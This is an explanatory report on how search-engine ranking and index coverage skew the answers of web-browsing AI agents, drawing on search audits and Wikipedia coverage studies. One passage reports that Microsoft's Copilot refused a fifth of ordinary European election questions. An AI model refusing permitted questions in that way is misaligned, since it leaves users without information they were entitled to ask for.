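# How search ranking and coverage biases shape the judgments of web-browsing AI agents

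## How search results reach a web-browsing agent's answer

A web-browsing agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, chooses which results to open, and answers from what it reads. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all work this way when they go online. OpenAI says ChatGPT already handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, though the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) adds that the company has not explained how it compared the two.

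The retrieval layer, which consists of the index, the ranking, the snippets and the page fetcher, determines which text from the web reaches the model. The user usually sees an answer with a few links, but never sees the list of search results behind it. If that list is biased, the answer may be biased in the same direction.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is any set-up that places retrieved documents in a model's input before the model answers. In the simplest version, software runs one search on the user's words and pastes in the results. In an agent, the model decides whether to search, writes the queries, and can search again after reading the first results. It can also answer from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its training without looking anything up.

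### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how shop sales changed in cities with such bans, and partly on how much weight to give those facts.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's process into deciding whether to search, writing queries, and writing the response. The decision to search depends on both the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the model's own tendency. When the researchers gave the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To try to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, they took system prompts that outsiders had extracted from three OpenAI models and gave one model's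 search instructions to another. The model o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140. The instructions therefore explained some of the difference between these two models, but most of it remained after the swap. An agent that answers the car question without searching cannot pick up a search engine's skew, but it relies on training data that may be years out of date.

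If the agent does search, it has to turn the question into short queries. "Car-free city centre benefits" and "car ban effect on shops" will bring back different pages from the same engine. Amani and colleagues found that most of the words in an agent's first queries come from the earlier conversation, so a user who has spent ten minutes complaining about traffic may well get queries that reflect the complaint. Developers can also restrict which sites the agent searches. ChatGPT now limits some of its queries to particular websites with the "site:" operator, which confines results to one domain. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, takes this to be a way of keeping out spam, which seems plausible, but it also excludes good pages on other sites from those queries.

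The search engine looks for matches to the query in its index, the stored collection of pages it can return. A program called a crawler fills the index by fetching and revisiting pages. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* (June 2026) describes Web IQ, the company's system for supplying web text to AI assistants. It states that if the crawler never discovers a page, revisits it too rarely or misreads its contents, no later stage can recover the evidence. The crawler also respects publishers' restrictions, so a newspaper that blocks it can be missing from the agent's answer too.

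Search results also depend on what other people search for. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the remedies ruling in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search, Mehta (2025) found that Google uses data from its users at every stage from crawling to ranking. The ruling cites an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days. Of these, 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Google's advantage was largest for rare, local and very recent queries. A smaller search engine is more likely to miss a document such as a small town's evaluation of its own pedestrian zone.

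Next the engine scores what it holds against the query and returns the top-k, the first k results. Older engines relied mainly on matching words, helped by records of what users had clicked. Web IQ starts from meaning. A neural network *f* converts the query *q* and each stored passage *x* into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s(q, x) = f(q) · f(x) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

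A passage scores close to 1 when its vector points in nearly the same direction as the query's. The score misses any distinction that the network did not learn. If passages about banning cars and passages about charging them at rush hour have almost the same vectors, the engine will return evidence about charges to an agent that asked about bans. Microsoft reasonably claims that the method helps content that word-matching and click records serve badly, but it replaces one possible skew with another, which comes from the text used to train the network. Site owners also write their pages to rank well, which gives a motoring lobby with a web team an advantage over a traffic engineer who publishes a PDF.

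Search engines show a snippet, or short extract, with each result, and an agent has little other information when choosing which pages to open. Because every extra word of input adds time and expense, Web IQ can skip the page and give the model selected passages, each with its source and some surrounding context. If a study found that shop takings fell in the first year of a car ban and recovered by the third, a passage that ended with the first year would be accurate but misleading. Opening the full page would correct this if the copy was current. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki reports that ChatGPT sometimes works from stored copies, after asking it for websites' latest home pages with live browsing switched off.

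The agent then combines what it has read with what its model learned in training. One contrary page may not change the answer if the model already holds a firm view that such bans work, but the first few results may determine the answer if it learned almost nothing about them. Readers cannot tell from the finished answer which of these happened. The citations are only a partial guide, since deployed agents base some claims on pages they retrieved but did not cite. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty for news, where retrieval, biases from training and filtering after the text is written are combined in one pipeline and outsiders see only the output.

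### Ranking bias and coverage bias

Ranking bias is a skew caused by the order in which a search engine lists the available pages. Suppose an index holds ten sound pages on car bans, five favourable and five critical. If the engine puts four favourable pages and one critical page in the top five, an agent that reads only those five sees a four-to-one majority in favour, even though the index is evenly split. If the engine had listed the same ten pages in reverse order, the agent would have read four critical pages and one favourable one.

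Coverage bias is a skew caused by what a collection contains or lacks, regardless of how its contents are ranked. Suppose ten cities have tried a ban. It went well in seven, which published evaluations in English. It went badly in the other three, which published only in the local language, on sites the crawler never visits. The index then contains only the seven successes, and changing the ranking can't add the missing failures. Wikipedia can have the same bias even when no search engine is involved, because readers can't find an article that nobody has written.

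An agent can get around ranking bias by reading further down the list or changing the query, but to get around coverage bias it has to search a different collection. In practice, the two biases are harder for an agent to tell apart than for a person. The engines behind the four platforms that Amani and colleagues studied returned on average between about 5 and 14 results per query, so an agent using them would usually not see a page at rank 30. Only someone who can look deeper into the index can tell whether a missing page ranked low or was not indexed.

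Both definitions also require a baseline, the distribution of results that an audit treats as unbiased. The example assumed an even split. If eight in ten of the sound studies favour car bans, then four favourable pages out of five is an accurate sample, and an evenly split list would be distorted. Much of the disagreement about whether search engines are biased is about which baseline to use.

### The political argument about search engines

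The worry is much older than language models. Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued in *Shaping the web*, first published in *The Information Society* in 2000, that search engines systematically exclude some sites and types of site, partly by design and partly by accident, and systematically give prominence to others. In the terms used above, they alleged both coverage bias and ranking bias.

According to *Searching Web Equality*, a summary from the time in The Wilson Quarterly, the web had perhaps 800 million pages. A 1999 study had found that no leading engine indexed more than 16% of them, and that all the leading engines together covered 42%. Yahoo's human editors accepted roughly one in four submitted pages. Other engines used crawlers, which were more likely to index pages with many links from valued sites. Links from other sites also seemed to help a page reach the first ten results.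 Introna and Nissenbaum feared that, as a result, popular, wealthy and powerful sites would crowd out the rest.

Introna and Nissenbaum considered this a political problem as well as a technical one. The web's architecture was open, and much of its public support came from the hope that it would give a hearing to people who lacked one elsewhere. Search engines that narrowed the web worked against that hope. Introna and Nissenbaum also doubted that the market was an acceptable corrective. There is good reason to share that doubt, since readers who never see a page can't notice that it is missing and switch to another engine. They proposed full disclosure of the engines' rules and more egalitarian ways of searching.

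The figures are now out of date, and whether the argument applies to agents depends on what happens when a model stands between the search engine and the reader. A model can run a dozen searches on the car question and look for the opposing case, which few people have the patience to do. But a person looking at a list of links can skip a dubious site or keep scrolling. Microsoft likewise argues that people can still use an imperfect ranking if they can inspect the results and correct for its flaws, whereas missing or outdated text in an AI system leads to reasoning errors. Microsoft sells retrieval and has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible enough to need testing.

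### Which index stands behind which agent

Few companies maintain a large index of the web. Google does, and according to Tech Policy Press, the Google trial record shows that Microsoft, Brave and OpenAI have built or are building their own.

Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Google Search and take their results from it. Microsoft says that Web IQ, which is built on its Bing search engine, supplies both ChatGPT and Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

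Claude's search has used Brave since March 2025. That month, Willison (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic Trust Center* that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data. Willison then had Claude run a search and found that its ten results matched Brave's exactly. By June 2026, the list also included TurboPuffer under web search, for all products except Claude for Government, according to StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*. TurboPuffer is a database for searching text by words or by meaning. It could hold an index of web pages or only reorder Brave's results, and Anthropic has published nothing that settles which, according to Xponent21's *What is turbopuffer?*

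ChatGPT has the most complicated search arrangement. In 2024 an OpenAI vice-president named Bing as one of its sources, but the company did not disclose the others (Fortune, 2024). At the 2025 hearing on remedies in the Google case, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified about OpenAI's efforts to build its own index. He said access to Google's data would get the company over its "cold start problem" with rare queries (Law360, *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI*). OpenAI now has its own index, and Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports data that show no difference in it between publishers that have licensed their content and those that have not.

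Rudzki, who works for Peec AI, a company that monitors how brands appear in AI search, gives the fullest description. For two months in the summer of 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers labeled each result with its origin. One of the four labels was "Labrador", which Rudzki identifies as OpenAI's own family of indexes, with separate ones for news, Wikipedia, medicine and other fields. The other three referred to outside services that scrape search results, including Google's. A colleague of Rudzki's also asked ChatGPT, and only ChatGPT, about a website with no search traffic, and Google's statistics for the site jumped on the days the colleague asked.

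However, Ahrefs' *Is ChatGPT Really Powered by Google?* found that 83% of the results ChatGPT chose did not appear in Google's results for the same queries. Both findings can be true if Google is one of several suppliers, which is how Ahrefs interprets its data. Both companies sell services to site owners who want to be visible in search, and neither could measure how much each supplier contributes, which remains undisclosed.

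Less is public about the search engines behind Grok and DeepSeek. Amani and colleagues logged thousands of their searches but refer only to "platform-specific search engines" with proprietary ranking methods. The choice of supplier matters, since Reddit ranks among the top sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but is missing from Claude's. Some of these differences may shrink because Judge Mehta ordered Google to share certain index data with qualified competitors. That data could fill gaps in smaller indexes, but it could also spread Google's own gaps more widely.

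### What it would mean for search to shape an agent's values

In this report, an agent's values are the pattern of verdicts, emphasis and trust it shows across many questions on which informed people differ. On the car question, the verdict is the agent's recommendation. Emphasis shows in whether the answer opens with clean air or struggling shopkeepers, and trust shows in whether the agent relies on the city's own evaluation or a motoring association's. A single answer reveals very little of the pattern, so identifying it takes a large number of such questions. The definition concerns behaviour and takes no position on whether a model wants anything. It also excludes plain errors, such as getting the date of a council vote wrong.

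The claim that search biases become an agent's values can mean two things. It may mean dependence, where the agent's answers are biased because its search results are, and the bias disappears when someone swaps the search tool. Or it may mean a lasting disposition, where the bias is in the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and persists with another search tool or with none.

An invented example shows how to distinguish dependence on a search engine from a lean in the model itself. Suppose an agent answers the same 100 questions about city planning three times, once with engine A, once with engine B and once without search. If it favours restrictions on cars in 70 answers with engine A but only 50 under each of the other conditions, it depends on engine A, and the developer could remove that dependence by changing supplier. If it favours them in 70 answers under all three conditions,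 the lean is in the model, and engine A isn't producing it at the time of answering. Engine A could still have contributed to the lean if the developer trained the model on earlier answers written from that engine's results, but showing this would take evidence about the training. Real agents will probably fall somewhere between these two patterns.

Swapping the search tool also doesn't fully isolate the tool's effect, because the model writes the queries and picks the pages. A bias in the model's weights can produce one-sided results from an even-handed search engine, and will do the same with the next engine. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every model the same preselected documents, but then they are no longer observing an agent that searches. With a commercial product, they may also be unable to hold the search tool constant. Rudzki found that in mid-August 2026 ChatGPT was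 running an experiment that prioritized its own shopping index over scraped results in 8% of chats, so two people who asked it the same question on the same afternoon could have received answers based on different retrieval systems.

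## Audits of what search engines rank first

Researchers look for skews in a search engine by auditing it from outside. They send it queries, record the results, score each one and compare the scores with a baseline. Most audits study engines built for people, and many focus on elections in the United States, where scoring is fairly simple because there are two parties.

### How researchers run an audit

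The most controlled audits use scripted browsers in place of people. In *The Matter of Chance*, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) ran two browsers on each of 100 identical virtual machines in Frankfurt. They divided these 200 simulated users among Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex. In February 2020, a week before many US states held their primaries, the browsers searched in sync for "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders". After each search, they collected at least the top 50 results and then deleted their history and cookies.

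The engines gave substantially different results, and some favoured different kinds of source for different candidates. Identical users of the same engine also sometimes got different lists. Urman and colleagues attributed this to randomness built into the engines, and concluded that what a user sees depends partly on chance. Auditors who search only once from one computer can therefore mistake random variation for bias. The same randomness affects the results an agent gets when it runs a query only once.

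Scripted searches hold time, place and wording constant, so a consistent difference between two engines must come from the engines. They don't show what real people see, because the researchers choose the queries. The searches may also run from a different place than real users' searches. Urman and colleagues searched for American candidates from Germany because they could afford only one region and feared that any single American region would bias the results. Engines also try to block automated searches, and Yandex blocked some of the team's browsers.

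Audits that run through browser extensions on volunteers' computers come closer to ordinary use. In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) used an extension to run 105 political queries in the weeks after Donald Trump's first inauguration. The extension ran each query in a normal window and an incognito window at the same time, so the researchers could compare the two lists and isolate the effect of personalization, meaning the changes Google makes to the results for a particular user.

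A browser extension can also record searches that people make for their own reasons. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) did this during the 2018 and 2020 US election campaigns in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. The second wave captured 227,659 Google result pages from 459 people. The researchers scored each news site from −1 to 1 according to whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter shared it more, and then compared strong Democrats with strong Republicans. In 2020 the gap was 0.037 in the news Google showed them, 0.096 in the results they followed and 0.134 in all the news they visited. The gap in what Google showed largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, other demographic differences and the wording of queries. Recording people's own searches made the study more realistic, but the researchers could not control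 who searched for what.

*Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2020) reports surveys in which Americans of different ideologies sometimes chose different terms to look up candidates. The differences were too small to make Google's results diverge.

These findings are evidence against the idea that Google puts partisans in separate bubbles. They don't show whether the results everyone shares are skewed, since a list that leans the same way for all users produces no difference between users. They also offer only limited reassurance about agents, because the volunteers differed most in what they chose to follow and visit, and in an agent the model makes those choices.

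### Separating the ranking from the supply of pages

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, devised a measure that separates ranking bias from a skew in the supply of items. Each item that matches a query *q* gets a score *s* between −1 and +1, with the two ends standing for the two sides. Input bias is the mean score of all *n* matching items:

IB(q) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

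This is the lean a user would see on average if the engine showed matching items at random. For the output, the measure first takes the mean score of the top *i* results, in ranked order:

B(q, i) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵢ) / i

It then averages these means over every *i* from 1 to *r*, the length of the list:

OB(q, r) = (B(q, 1) + B(q, 2) + … + B(q, r)) / r

Ranking bias is what remains after subtracting the input:

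RB(q, r) = OB(q, r) − IB(q)

Suppose only five items match a query, and the engine lists them in an order that gives the scores +1, +1, 0, −1, −1. The input bias is 0. The means of the top one, two, three, four and five results are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.25 and 0, and the output bias is the average of these means, about 0.58. Since the input was balanced, all of the output bias is ranking bias. If the engine reversed the list, the output bias would be about −0.58.

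In a list of five results, the averaging gives the first a weight of about 0.46 and the last a weight of 0.04. Kulshrestha and colleagues chose this weighting because people look at the top results more and trust them more. An agent that receives all five snippets in one block may weigh them differently. If it weighed them equally, the list in the example would have no net lean for it.

Input bias is close to coverage bias, but it also depends on the query, which picks out the matching items from the whole collection. To calculate it, researchers need every matching item, including those the engine doesn't show. Twitter made this possible in 2015 by offering a live stream of tweets. Over a week with two presidential primary debates, Kulshrestha and colleagues collected more than 8.2 million tweets that matched 25 queries. Every ten minutes they also saved the top 20 tweets that Twitter's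 own search displayed. They scored each tweet by the likely party lean of its author, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed. In their results, positive numbers lean Democratic and negative ones Republican:

| Query on Twitter | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
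| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

Most of the Democratic lean in the search results for Sanders was already present in the tweets before ranking. For Jeb Bush, the ranking turned a slight Democratic lean into a clear Republican one. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets only by retweet count, most of the ranking biases were close to Twitter's own. A preference for popular posts could therefore explain much of the effect without any political intent.

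The scores measure the political leanings of the users who tweeted, not the content of their tweets. Trump's positive score means that Democratic-leaning users wrote many of the top tweets about him. The tweets that the researchers sampled from those users criticized or mocked him.

The measure only partly works for web search. Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2018), in *Search bias quantification*, also ran the candidates' names and the debate queries through Google, but they could not collect every web page that matches a query, so they could calculate only output bias. It averaged 0.63 for Democratic candidates and −0.26 for Republican ones, so Google's results usually leaned towards the candidate's own party. This was partly because about 24% of the results for candidates were their own websites and social media profiles. Someone who searches for a politician's name may well want that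 politician's website, so it would be odd to count this as a fault in the ranking.

Even the Twitter half of the work is now hard to repeat. MPI-SWS, the institute behind it, has had to retire its public scoring tool, *Search-Political-Bias-of-Users*, because Twitter has restricted free data collection since 2023.

Auditors who cannot see all the pages a search engine had to choose from can partly work around this by treating the results it displayed as the full pool. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, compared the plain average lean of Google's result pages with an average that gave higher-ranked results more weight. They collected the pages from 187 volunteers and scored sites by the relative shares of registered Democrats and Republicans who had linked to them on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further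 left than those at the top, so Google's ordering moved the weighted average to the right. This comparison shows the effect of ranking among the pages Google chose to show, but gives no information about the pages it left out.

### Four engines and two chatbots before the 2024 elections

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint audit of search engines and chatbots. Bots searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the days before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. They used home internet addresses in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland, Portugal and 15 US counties, typed and scrolled at a human pace, and collected about 4,360 first pages of results. The researchers also asked similar questions of Microsoft's Copilot, which had live web access, and ChatGPT,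 which did not, and analysed 205 answers.

The queries named no party or politician. Typical ones were "european elections choose party" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024". Damião and colleagues counted mentions of parties, politicians and issues in the links and headlines, and in the full text of the chatbots' answers, rather than scoring the websites. They then compared each political family's share of the mentions with its poll standing, previous election result and share of media coverage.

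In Europe, results from all four engines mentioned the radical right more than any other party family. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than all the others combined. The radical right's share of party mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its share of seats after the 2019 election, and 17 above its share of media coverage. The pattern held in most countries, including Ireland and Portugal, where these parties were weak. However, mentions of any party were fairly rare, and on Bing only 7% of the European results contained one.

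In the United States, the two parties got similar numbers of mentions, with a small but consistent tilt towards Republicans. The larger difference was in the issues covered. Damião and colleagues used two pre-election surveys to determine which party's voters cared more about each issue. When the bots searched for the most important issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republicans. That figure includes the economy, which mattered to voters of both parties. Without it, the figure was 62%. The other three engines were more balanced and leaned slightly towards Democrats' priorities.

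The European result is probably too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear because a headline warning voters about the far right counts as a mention of the far right, just as a link to a far-right party's own website does. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure tone, but argue that visibility affects votes whatever the tone. The evidence is also narrower than the number of pages suggests. The European pages came from only six queries, in English and in each country's main language, and bots that send the same query at the same moment get nearly the same page. To account for this, the researchers ran additional tests that treated each query as one observation, which is the right approach but leaves few observations.

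The chatbots were more balanced overall. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but no more than the media did, and both chatbots gave the Greens more attention than most of the benchmarks suggested. Copilot refused to answer a fifth of the European questions.

The most relevant finding for agents is that the mix of topics in Copilot's answers to the American questions about issues closely resembled the mix in results from Bing, which Copilot uses to search the web. We would expect this resemblance if the topics in search results carry over into answers. Both mixes were fairly balanced, and Copilot's slight lean towards issues that matter much more to Democrats was not statistically significant.

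Copilot's resemblance to Bing is weak evidence that it took its mix of issues from Bing, though. ChatGPT, which had no web access, also mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public, so a model could produce a balanced mix without Bing. The resemblance also doesn't seem to have held in Europe, where Damião and colleagues list all four search engines and ChatGPT, but not Copilot, as mentioning the radical right most often. If Copilot had simply repeated Bing's results, it would have been on the list.

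The sample is also very small. Only 77 of the 205 answers concerned the US election, and they came from two chatbots and four prompts. Even if all 77 were independent and came from Copilot, a finding that half of them shared some feature would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike. The records also have problems, since the paper's methods section counts 174 answers instead of 205, and its list of set-ups dates the automated European runs of ChatGPT to June 2025, a year after the European election. A convincing test would need hundreds of different questions and a record of what Bing returned to Copilot for each one.

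### Engines that differ more than their users do

The election audits mostly compare engines that serve a mainstream Western audience. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) included two less similar engines, Yandex and Mojeek, a small British engine with its own index. Local specialists wrote neutral queries, such as "gay rights", and hostile ones, such as "gay agenda", for each language. Scripted browsers sent these to Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek from cities in eight countries between April and June 2024. The analysis covers some 561,000 results from Britain, France and Germany, where the company NewsGuard had rated many of the websites.

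The search engine mattered far more than the country or the language. On average, a first page of ten results contained 0.1 sites below NewsGuard's trustworthiness threshold on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek. For queries about topics, Google and Bing leaned slightly left, while Yandex and Mojeek leaned right.

The wording of the query also mattered more on some engines than on others. When queries changed from neutral to hostile, the share of results from sites NewsGuard had flagged for disinformation rose from 2% to 14% on Yandex, from 3% to 9% on Mojeek, and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google. It stayed below 0.5% on Bing. An agent that repeats a user's hostile phrasing in its queries would therefore get much worse sources from Yandex than from Bing.

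According to Rönnback and colleagues, Mojeek says it favours less well-known sources, so some of its difference from Google may be deliberate. Its index may also lack many reliable pages that Google holds. The audit can't separate these explanations because it covered only the top ten results. Within those ten, Rönnback and colleagues found no consistent tendency for partisan or unreliable sites to rank higher for queries about topics. They note that earlier work found a political skew in the order of results only when it included results below the tenth. For an agent that receives ten results, the order would then matter less than which ten the engine returns.

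None of these audits tested Brave, which has supplied Claude's search results, or OpenAI's own index. Search engines differ so much that findings about Google or Bing are a poor guide to either.

### Why the results conflict

Audits that seem to contradict each other can both be right if they measured different things. Damião and colleagues looked at issues and found that Google favoured Republican ones before the 2024 election. Conference notes on snurb.info describe another scripted audit, of about 305,000 Google and Bing results from the same months, which looked at sources and found that left-leaning ones were prominent for neutral queries. If Google's top result were an immigration story from a left-leaning newspaper, it would count for the left in an audit of sources and for the right in an audit of issues.

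Audits also differ in which parts of the results page they include. Rönnback and colleagues excluded news panels so that they could compare engines directly. Damião and colleagues included them and found that most of Google's mentions of the radical right were in news results. An agent whose search tool returns a plain list of links may never receive those panels, and the audit that excluded them would then be the better guide to what the agent reads.

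The deeper disagreement is about the baseline. In Damião and colleagues' audit, the radical right's excess on Google falls from 30 points to 17 when media coverage replaces the polls as the standard. European news outlets already gave these parties more attention than their votes would justify, so a search engine that only passed on the news would look biased compared with the polls but neutral compared with media coverage. The remaining 17 points are better evidence of an effect of the engines themselves, though engines also draw on many pages from outside the popular outlets in the media sample.

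Every baseline for measuring skew has a weakness. Equal attention for all parties would give a fringe party as much space as the government. Using past votes favours whoever won the last election. Damião and colleagues describe early work by Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi that used the average of several search engines, but an average can't reveal a skew that all the engines share, such as the one in Europe. Rönnback and colleagues point out that a number of engines are interfaces to Google or Bing, so agreement between engines is less informative than it looks.

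Scoring sites by who shares them still requires choosing a zero point. On the scale that Robertson and colleagues used in 2018 and 2020, a site scores zero if equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans share it. The New York Times scores −0.26 and the Washington Post −0.23, so a results page of large national newspapers would score below zero. The researchers warn that zero does not mean neutral, and that a negative score is not in itself evidence of a left-leaning bias.

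Two accounts of Google's search results published in 2019 differ partly because of which pages they counted. Metaxa and colleagues studied the first page of Google results for every candidate for Congress in 2018, more than 3,000 people (Stanford News, 2019). The sources were mostly centrist, with some from the centre-left, and the researchers found no bias for either party. They had excluded social media, campaign websites and encyclopedia entries. This removed the pages that candidates control, which had contributed to the lean in the 2015 Google results.

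The other account came from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets. Its *Audit Finds Evidence of Google's Bias Toward These Media Outlets* (2019) reported on a Northwestern University audit of Google's Top Stories panel. The panel favoured a very small number of outlets, most of them left-leaning. AllSides took this as evidence of bias, and it may be, but Damião and colleagues note that many widely trusted American outlets are rated left-leaning. An engine that favoured large, trusted outlets and ignored politics could produce the same panel.

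Image search raises the same problem outside party politics. Urman and colleagues cite several studies that found gender or racial bias in search results, including a study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) of image results for different occupations. If women make up a quarter of an occupation and a quarter of the people in its pictures, the results match the workforce but show half as many women as an equal split would. Researchers cannot choose between these baselines by measurement alone, because the choice depends on whether the pictures should show the occupation as it is or avoid reinforcing the imbalance.

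Auditors can also mistake a skewed query for skewed ranking. On Twitter, "republican debate" and "rep debate" referred to the same event, but the output bias was 0.53 for one and 0.31 for the other, so an audit's result could depend on which query it used. Trielli and Diakopoulos found Google less sensitive to wording, at least for candidates' names, but Rönnback and colleagues found large effects on Yandex and Mojeek with more loaded phrases. An audit that uses only neutral queries will therefore miss any bias that comes from an agent's own phrasing.

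A skewed supply of pages is harder to rule out. In the Sanders figures, the input bias was 0.55 and the output bias was 0.71, so most of the bias was present before Twitter ranked the tweets. Anyone who saw only the output would probably have blamed the ranking for all of it. Kulshrestha and colleagues could separate the two because they had the full stream of matching tweets. Nobody outside Google or Microsoft has the equivalent for the web, so an audit of either company's search engine can show that its results lean relative to some baseline, but not how much of that lean the ranking added.

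## Studies of what Wikipedia covers and leaves out

Researchers can inspect Wikipedia's whole collection, which they can't do with a web search engine. The list of articles, their edit histories, and the debates about deleting them are all public. To find coverage bias, researchers still need a view of what the encyclopedia ought to contain as a baseline.

*A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (Redi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 250 references to classify knowledge gaps. All five authors worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The taxonomy separates gaps among readers and editors from gaps in content, and divides the content gaps into two groups. Representation gaps concern the subjects that articles cover, and include gender, geography, language, recency, wealth, sexual orientation and cultural background.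 Interaction gaps concern the form of the content, such as missing pictures or prose too hard for the average adult. Representation gaps matter more here because an agent that reads text loses little when an article has no picture.

### What a coverage gap does to a neutral ranking

Suppose 100 people in some field, 60 men and 40 women, equally merit a Wikipedia article, but Wikipedia has articles on 90% of the men and 60% of the women. That makes 54 articles on men and 24 on women. If a search engine ranks these 78 articles without regard to gender, on average about 31% of its results will be about women, although women are 40% of the people who merit an article.

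In general, if women make up a share *p* of the people who merit an article, and Wikipedia covers a fraction *c*<sub>w</sub> of the women and *c*<sub>m</sub> of the men, women's expected share of the results is:

p·c<sub>w</sub> / (p·c<sub>w</sub> + (1 − p)·c<sub>m</sub>)

For a given *p*, women's share of the results depends only on the ratio of the two coverage rates. If Wikipedia covered 9% of the men and 6% of the women, women would still get 31% of the results. If it covered 10% of each, they would get 40%, so an encyclopedia can be very incomplete without being biased.

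By Kulshrestha and colleagues' measure, all of the shortfall in the example is input bias rather than ranking bias. An auditor who used Wikipedia's contents as the baseline would find no bias, and would conclude that an engine with women in 40% of its results favoured them. An agent that read all 78 articles would still find women in only 31% of them.

### Counting biographies against an outside list

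As of 20 June 2026, 20.38% of English Wikipedia's 2,135,812 biographies were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write missing biographies of women. The share was about 15.5% when the group started in 2015 and passed 20% in December 2024. Smith reports in *Celebrating a Milestone* that 408,183 of 2,040,570 biographies were about women at that point. By March 2026, the Women in Red count was 430,722 of 2,119,863. Women therefore made up about 28% of the net increase between December 2024 and March 2026, although the group changed its counting tool during that period. Even at that rate, the overall share rises slowly because there are already so many biographies.

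Women's 20% share of biographies isn't enough to measure the bias, because nobody knows what share of the people who merit an article are women. History limits how high that share could be. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) found that women were 12% of the subjects born before 1907 and 25% of the living ones.

One way to get a baseline is to use an outside list of notable people. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) used three: about 120,000 names from the database Freebase, about 11,340 from MIT's Pantheon project on historical fame, and 4,002 artists and scientists from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Six language editions of Wikipedia covered the women on these lists about as well as the men, and most covered the women slightly better.

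However, two of the lists depend on Wikipedia. Pantheon includes only people with articles in more than 25 language editions of Wikipedia, and Freebase takes some of its data from Wikipedia. Murray's list is more independent, but only 88 of its 4,002 people are women. If Murray left out the same women as Wikipedia did, the comparison can't show that they are missing.

In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) tested for gender bias without a reference list. If editors demand more of women before they accept an article, the women who get in should be better known than the men. The researchers used the number of language editions with an article on each person as a rough measure of fame. After they allowed for profession and decade of birth, women appeared in 13% more editions than men. Among people born since 1900 who appeared in just one edition,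 there were 5.62 men for every woman, compared with 4.94 if gender had made no difference.

This is reasonable evidence of a higher bar for women, but articles on thousands of little-known footballers would also lower men's average fame, even if editors treated men and women in the same profession alike. Controlling for profession reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the categories are broad. The researchers did not think their data supported the claim for people born before 1900.

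Studies of a single profession have better baselines, because researchers can list everyone in it. Venus (2024), in *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, followed more than 32,000 economists from 2001 to 2019. Women were 53% less likely than men to have an entry. Among economists with similar citations, prizes, fellowships and editorial posts, the gap was 9%, and it closed over the period. The 9% figure is the better estimate of how much Wikipedia's editors contributed to the gap, but it is adjusted for citations and prizes, which may not be fair measures of merit. Venus cites research that found gender differences in how economists evaluate papers and credit joint work. If those differences reflect bias, the 9% figure understates the gap between equally deserving women and men.

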